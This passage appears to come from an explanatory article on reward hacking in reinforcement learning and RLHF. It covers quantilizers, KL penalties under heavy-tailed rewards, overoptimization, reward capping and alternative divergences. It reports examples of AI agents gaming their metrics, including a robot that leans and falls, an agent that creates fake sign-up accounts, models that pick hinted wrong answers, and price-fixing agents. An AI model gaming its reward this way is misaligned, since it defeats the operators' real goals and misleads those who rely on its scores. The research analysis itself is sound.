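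Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In each game, the metric differed from the true aim. In one, the aim was for a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, but the metric was how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximize the metric leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than agents trained on the metric in all three games.

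The comparison with plain imitation was less favourable. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only one of the three in which the guarantee applied. A shortage of examples may be part of the reason, because a quantilizer learns only from the top-scoring games. Carey had 380 recorded games of pinball, so the top eighth contained fewer than 50.

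## Training a model on a heavy-tailed reward

A quantilizer limits how far an agent's choices can move from ordinary behaviour. Developers of language models usually apply a looser limit, which can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, uses scores from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reward is therefore a metric, G + X, where the goal G is how good the answer really is.

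A reward model that learned from ordinary answers may be badly wrong about strange ones. Developers therefore penalise the trained model for moving away from its starting point, and measure the distance by the KL divergence:

KL = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)),

where Q(y) is the starting model's probability of producing the text y, and P(y) is the trained model's. The unit is the nat. A model that never changes costs 0 nats, and one that keeps only the better half of its answers costs ln 2, or 0.69. Training aims for the highest value of

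average reward − β · KL,

where a smaller β lets the model move further.

### High reward at almost no cost

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty cannot limit the average reward when rewards are heavy-tailed. If the starting reward distribution is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original (Theorem 1).

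The proof raises the chance of a reward above some high threshold t and scales down everything else to make room. Suppose the starting rewards follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3 and a minimum of 1. One reward in a billion exceeds 1,000, and those that do average 1,500. Raising their share to one in 1,000 adds about 1.5 to the average reward. The cost is

0.001 · ln(0.001/0.000000001) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.013 nats.

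The extreme rewards have become a million times as likely, but the penalty includes only the logarithm of that factor, 13.8, multiplied by 1/1,000. Higher thresholds increase the reward gained relative to the penalty. The table's last column gives the most that the same KL divergence could add to a standard normal reward.

| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | Rise in average reward | Cost in nats | Largest rise for a normal reward |
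|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.0128 | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 150 | 0.0031 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 15,000 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

Theorem 2 covers the light-tailed case, in which a limited KL divergence allows only a limited rise. One way to see this is through a standard inequality. For any s above 0, the new average is at most

(KL + ln E[e^(s·reward)])/s,

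where E is an average over the starting model. With a light tail, E[e^(s·reward)] is finite for some s, so the average has a ceiling. With a heavy tail it is infinite for every s, and the inequality sets no limit.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but its reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each text by a factor that depends only on the text's reward, and derive the token-by-token choices that produce the new probabilities. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed, the reward can therefore grow without limit while the average value of the goal returns to its starting point.

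Such a model would be hard to recognise. The model in the last row of the table behaves almost exactly like the starting model except in one text out of 100,000. Someone who read 10,000 of its texts would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

A small KL divergence doesn't protect the goal either if bad outcomes are heavy-tailed, as many of the harms in the earlier section are. Changing one output in 1,000 so that it causes a harm greater than 1,000 lowers the average by 1.5, and the KL divergence is the same 0.013 nats.

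The theorems show that these policies exist, but training may not find them. A run that samples a million texts from the starting model has a 0.1% chance of finding one with a one-in-a-billion reward, so it would have to reach the extreme texts through less extreme ones, or by planning. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow large. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. In their toy model, a policy can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits an error, and how severe the exploit is. Once the average reward is very high, lowering the quality reduces the reward less than exploiting errors less often does.

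### The gap in Theorem 4

The reassuring result is Theorem 4, which states that if the goal and the error are both light-tailed and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal under the best policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. Kwa and colleagues also assume that the goal and the error are independent, although the formal statement leaves this out.

The printed proof appears circular. It splits the texts at the median reward and shows that the average goal is at least half the average below the median plus half the overall average. It then assumes the overall average is infinite, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove.

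Independence does give a direct argument. The best policy multiplies each text's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Since the reward is G + X, the factor splits into e^(G/β) · e^(X/β). If G and X are independent, the part with X cancels, which leaves

average goal = E[G · e^(G/β)]/E[e^(G/β)].

The formula no longer contains the error. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use the same expression in *Whether or Where?*, their work on best-of-n selection, and note that its value never falls as β shrinks. So as long as a best policy exists, the goal ends up at least as high as it started, whatever the error. The error still wastes part of the budget. If both quantities are standard normal and β is 0.5, the goal and the error each rise by 2, and the error uses half of the 4 nats.

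However, a best policy exists only if E[e^(X/β)] is finite, and a light tail doesn't guarantee this for every β. If the error is exponential with a mean of 1, this expectation is finite only for β above 1. With a standard normal goal, the best policy's average goal is 1/β, which approaches 1 as β falls to 1. When β is 1 or less, reward minus penalty has no maximum. Theorem 4 therefore needs a stronger condition, such as the tails of both the goal and the error falling faster than every exponential, as normal tails do. If the error is heavy-tailed, no best policy exists for any β.

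### Overoptimization with light tails

In practice, RLHF can make a model do worse on the intended goal even when nothing looks heavy-tailed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against imperfect reward models and judged the results with a stronger reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that optimizing the weaker models' scores eventually lowered the stronger model's score, an effect called overoptimization.

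The most likely explanation is that the error depends on the goal. Suppose 99% of a model's texts are ordinary. Their true value follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model measures it exactly. The other 1% are confident nonsense with a true value of −5, but the reward model gives them normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the best policy at each penalty strength.

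| β | Share of nonsense | Average reward | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 0 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4.3% | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| 0.67 | 23% | 2.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6.8 | −3.6 |

Every tail here is light. Performance on the goal rises, then collapses, because the highest scores come mostly from texts the reward model judges least reliably.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version for best-of-n selection. Suppose the goal is bounded and the errors are normally distributed but vary most at one level of the goal. Selecting from more and more candidates then moves the result towards that level, even if that level is worse than a random choice. One simulated reward model failed in this way even though it ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

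Dependence between the goal and the error isn't always harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider a goal and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. Among options with a metric above a high cut-off m, the expected goal is about m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the expected goal is about 0.6m when c = 0.5 and about m when c = −0.5.

Kwa and colleagues also favour dependence as the explanation, but they mention two others. A more powerful search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or the reward models Gao and co-authors used might have had heavier tails.

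### Measured tails of reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling 7B-alpha, with about 7 billion. They used the models to score 30,000 random strings of tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. The smaller model's rewards for random strings looked roughly normal, as did Starling's rewards for the chatbot's texts. An outlier made it unclear whether Starling's rewards for random strings were also roughly normal.

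A sample of 16,000 gives little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so they also searched directly for strings with high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot, but the chatbot was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chatbot. That is about 1,000 times the divergence in the first row of the earlier table, for about an eightieth of the gain.

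These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed too, since heavy tails in the goal and the error would rarely cancel out. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, and both models are now old.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary text from familiar prompts. But when they trained a model with a KL penalty to attack a reward model using raw token codes, which need not form sensible text, the rewards had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. A tail measured on the starting model's texts may therefore not describe the texts that training finds.

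*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated a separate reward tail for each of 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers per prompt, and found that the tails varied widely. But the paper scaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and called a tail "heavy" if many answers scored close to the maximum. Bounded rewards are never heavy-tailed in the sense used here, so the variation is not evidence that Theorem 1 applies.

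The tail of the rewards is also a poor guide to whether optimization will make answers worse. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. Choosing the program that a 7-billion-parameter Starling model scored highest out of 32 gave a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random. The spread of the top scores predicted such failures worse than chance. The correctness of the top-scoring answers predicted them very well, as did the reward model's overall accuracy at ranking answers.

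### Pass-or-fail rewards, money and user counts

Many models now train on tasks that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. When the reward is 0 or 1, a model can't get the large gain in average reward from a small KL divergence that Theorem 1 describes. For any reward between 0 and 1, the average can rise by at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.013 nats can raise it by at most about 0.08.

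Money and user counts have no such limit in practice. Suppose an agent is rewarded for new sign-ups to an app and can run a script that creates 10 million fake accounts. If training raises the probability that it runs the script from one in a billion to one in 10,000, the average reward rises by 1,000 sign-ups, and the KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.001 nats. If the reward were 1 for reaching a monthly target and 0 for missing it, the same change would raise the average by at most 0.0001.

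Bounding a reward limits the size of its errors but doesn't make it correct. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) used only rewards between 0 and 1. In one task, half of the multiple-choice questions included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for giving that answer. In these experiments, optimizing a model's instructions for flawed rewards generally increased cheating and lowered the score the researchers actually wanted to raise. The harm from a cheat can also far exceed the reward, as with price-fixing by the shopkeeping agents.

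### Capping the reward

The simplest way to make a heavy-tailed reward light-tailed is to cap it. Researchers who train agents on Atari video games commonly limit every change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues consider this harmless because the researchers don't care about the exact points.

A cap on profit changes the task. The new business in the earlier example, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $1 million, was worth about $800 on average. An agent whose reward is capped at $1,000 would value the same business at −$199, so it would never start one.

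A cap on losses is more dangerous. The seller of crash insurance described earlier lost an average of $80 a month. If every monthly loss above $10,000 were recorded as $10,000, the same business would appear to earn about $350 a month. Asset returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent can lose far more than the cap, and capped rewards give it no incentive to limit those rare losses.

The cap must also apply to each outcome separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded function of the average reward doesn't help. A policy can make a few outcomes extreme with almost no increase in KL divergence, raising the average to a level where the function is nearly flat. Improving other outcomes then barely increases the function's value.

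Rescaling rewards matters only for training that averages them. Best-of-n selection depends only on how the rewards rank, so if all rewards are positive, replacing each with its logarithm or its eighth power doesn't change any choice.

### Penalties other than KL

A stronger penalty can keep the reward uncapped but make extreme shifts expensive. One candidate is the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = Σ P(y)²/Q(y) − 1,

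which grows with the ratio P/Q itself, where the KL divergence grows with its logarithm. The three policies in the first table cost 0.0128, 0.0031 and 0.0005 nats. Their chi-squared divergences are about 1,000, 10 billion and 10^17.

The average reward can rise by at most its starting standard deviation times √χ². For the Pareto reward with α = 3, the standard deviation is 0.87. A small, even shift with a KL divergence of 0.0128 nats has a χ² of about 0.026, and no policy with that χ² can raise the average reward by more than 0.14.

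This requires a finite variance, which many of the outcomes in earlier sections may lack. Zhang and colleagues use a broader family, the Rényi divergences:

D_k = ln(Σ P(y)^k · Q(y)^(1−k))/(k − 1).

D_k approaches the KL divergence as k approaches 1, and D₂ is ln(1 + χ²). As k grows, D_k approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio P/Q, which a quantilizer limits. For a power-law reward, their formula for the best policy requires α to be above k/(k − 1). With α = 1.3, as in the AngelList data, k would have to exceed 4.3.

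These penalties are safer because the best policy gives less extra weight to texts with extreme rewards. In the formula with k = 2, each text's weight is proportional to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, so a text 1,000 above the threshold gets ten times the weight of one 100 above it. Under a KL penalty with β = 100, it would get about 8,100 times the weight.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound for stretched-exponential tails, exp(−x^b). The average reward can rise by at most a constant plus a multiple of (D_k + another constant)^(1/b). When b is 0.5, the possible gain grows no faster than the square of the divergence. The bound doesn't apply to lognormals or power laws, whose tails are heavier than any stretched exponential. It is loose for small changes, since it stays above zero even if the model hasn't changed. It also limits only the reward, so it cannot show that the goal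 improves.

Their experiments are encouraging on that last point. They made a light-tailed reward heavy-tailed by raising its absolute value to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, and judged the trained models with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties with k from 2 to 10, it typically rose and levelled off. Part of the difference may arise because the Rényi penalties were stronger, since β was 1 throughout and D_k never falls as k rises.

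Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee about the true goal. They apply the chi-squared penalty to the states an agent reaches as well as its actions, since one unusual action can lead to a long series of unusual states. In traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and RLHF, penalising states gave better results on the true goal than the usual penalty on actions, and chi-squared often did better than KL.

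Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case. Let ρ be the correlation between reward and goal under the starting policy, and g the rise in average reward, in standard deviations. The goal then rises by at least

ρ·g − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

of its own standard deviations. With ρ = 0.8 and g = 1, the goal is certain to rise by 0.38 if χ² is 1.5, but might fall by 0.24 if χ² is 4. Training directly for the worst case gave Liu and colleagues better worst-case results than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. Both approaches need finite variances, and the guarantee doesn't cover states that the starting policy never visits.

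Caution reduces the gain when the reward is accurate. In mathematics and multiple-choice tests by Hsu and colleagues, selection with KL-style weights eventually lowered accuracy as the number of candidate answers grew towards 1,024. Chi-squared weights prevented the decline, but accuracy stopped improving early. Adjusting the penalty to each prompt worked better, though the estimates it relies on are noisy with fewer than about 50 answers.

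Where people can check a sample of answers, limiting how many candidates are compared may be enough. Gui and colleagues used half of their data to choose this limit and the other half to test it. In the six combinations with bad top scores, the limit raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points over always choosing from 32 candidates. This test didn't measure what happens in larger searches. For example, a fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 answers can change the average result of choosing from 32 by at most 0.3% of the goal's range.

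### Robust averages

When an agent learns from real payoffs, one lucky result can also dominate its estimate of an option's value. This problem is central to research on heavy-tailed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The usual solution is to replace the ordinary average with an estimate that extreme results cannot dominate.

One such method, the median of means, splits the results into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. Another ignores results above a cap, but raises the cap as data accumulate. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 method by Behnamnia and co-authors, which averages e^(−s·reward) for some positive s and uses a logarithm to convert that average back to the reward scale. If 999 payoffs are 1 and one is a million, the ordinary average is about 1,001, while this method with s = 0.1 gives 1.01.

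If the million was a recording error, 1.01 is the better answer because it keeps the agent from chasing the error. If the million was a real success that happens once in 1,000 attempts, the agent will undervalue the option by a factor of about 1,000. The median of means has a milder form of the same bias. In the earlier venture example, the average investment returned 1.72x but the median portfolio of ten returned only 1.3x, so using groups of ten would understate the average by about a quarter. Larger groups reduce the bias but take longer to fill.
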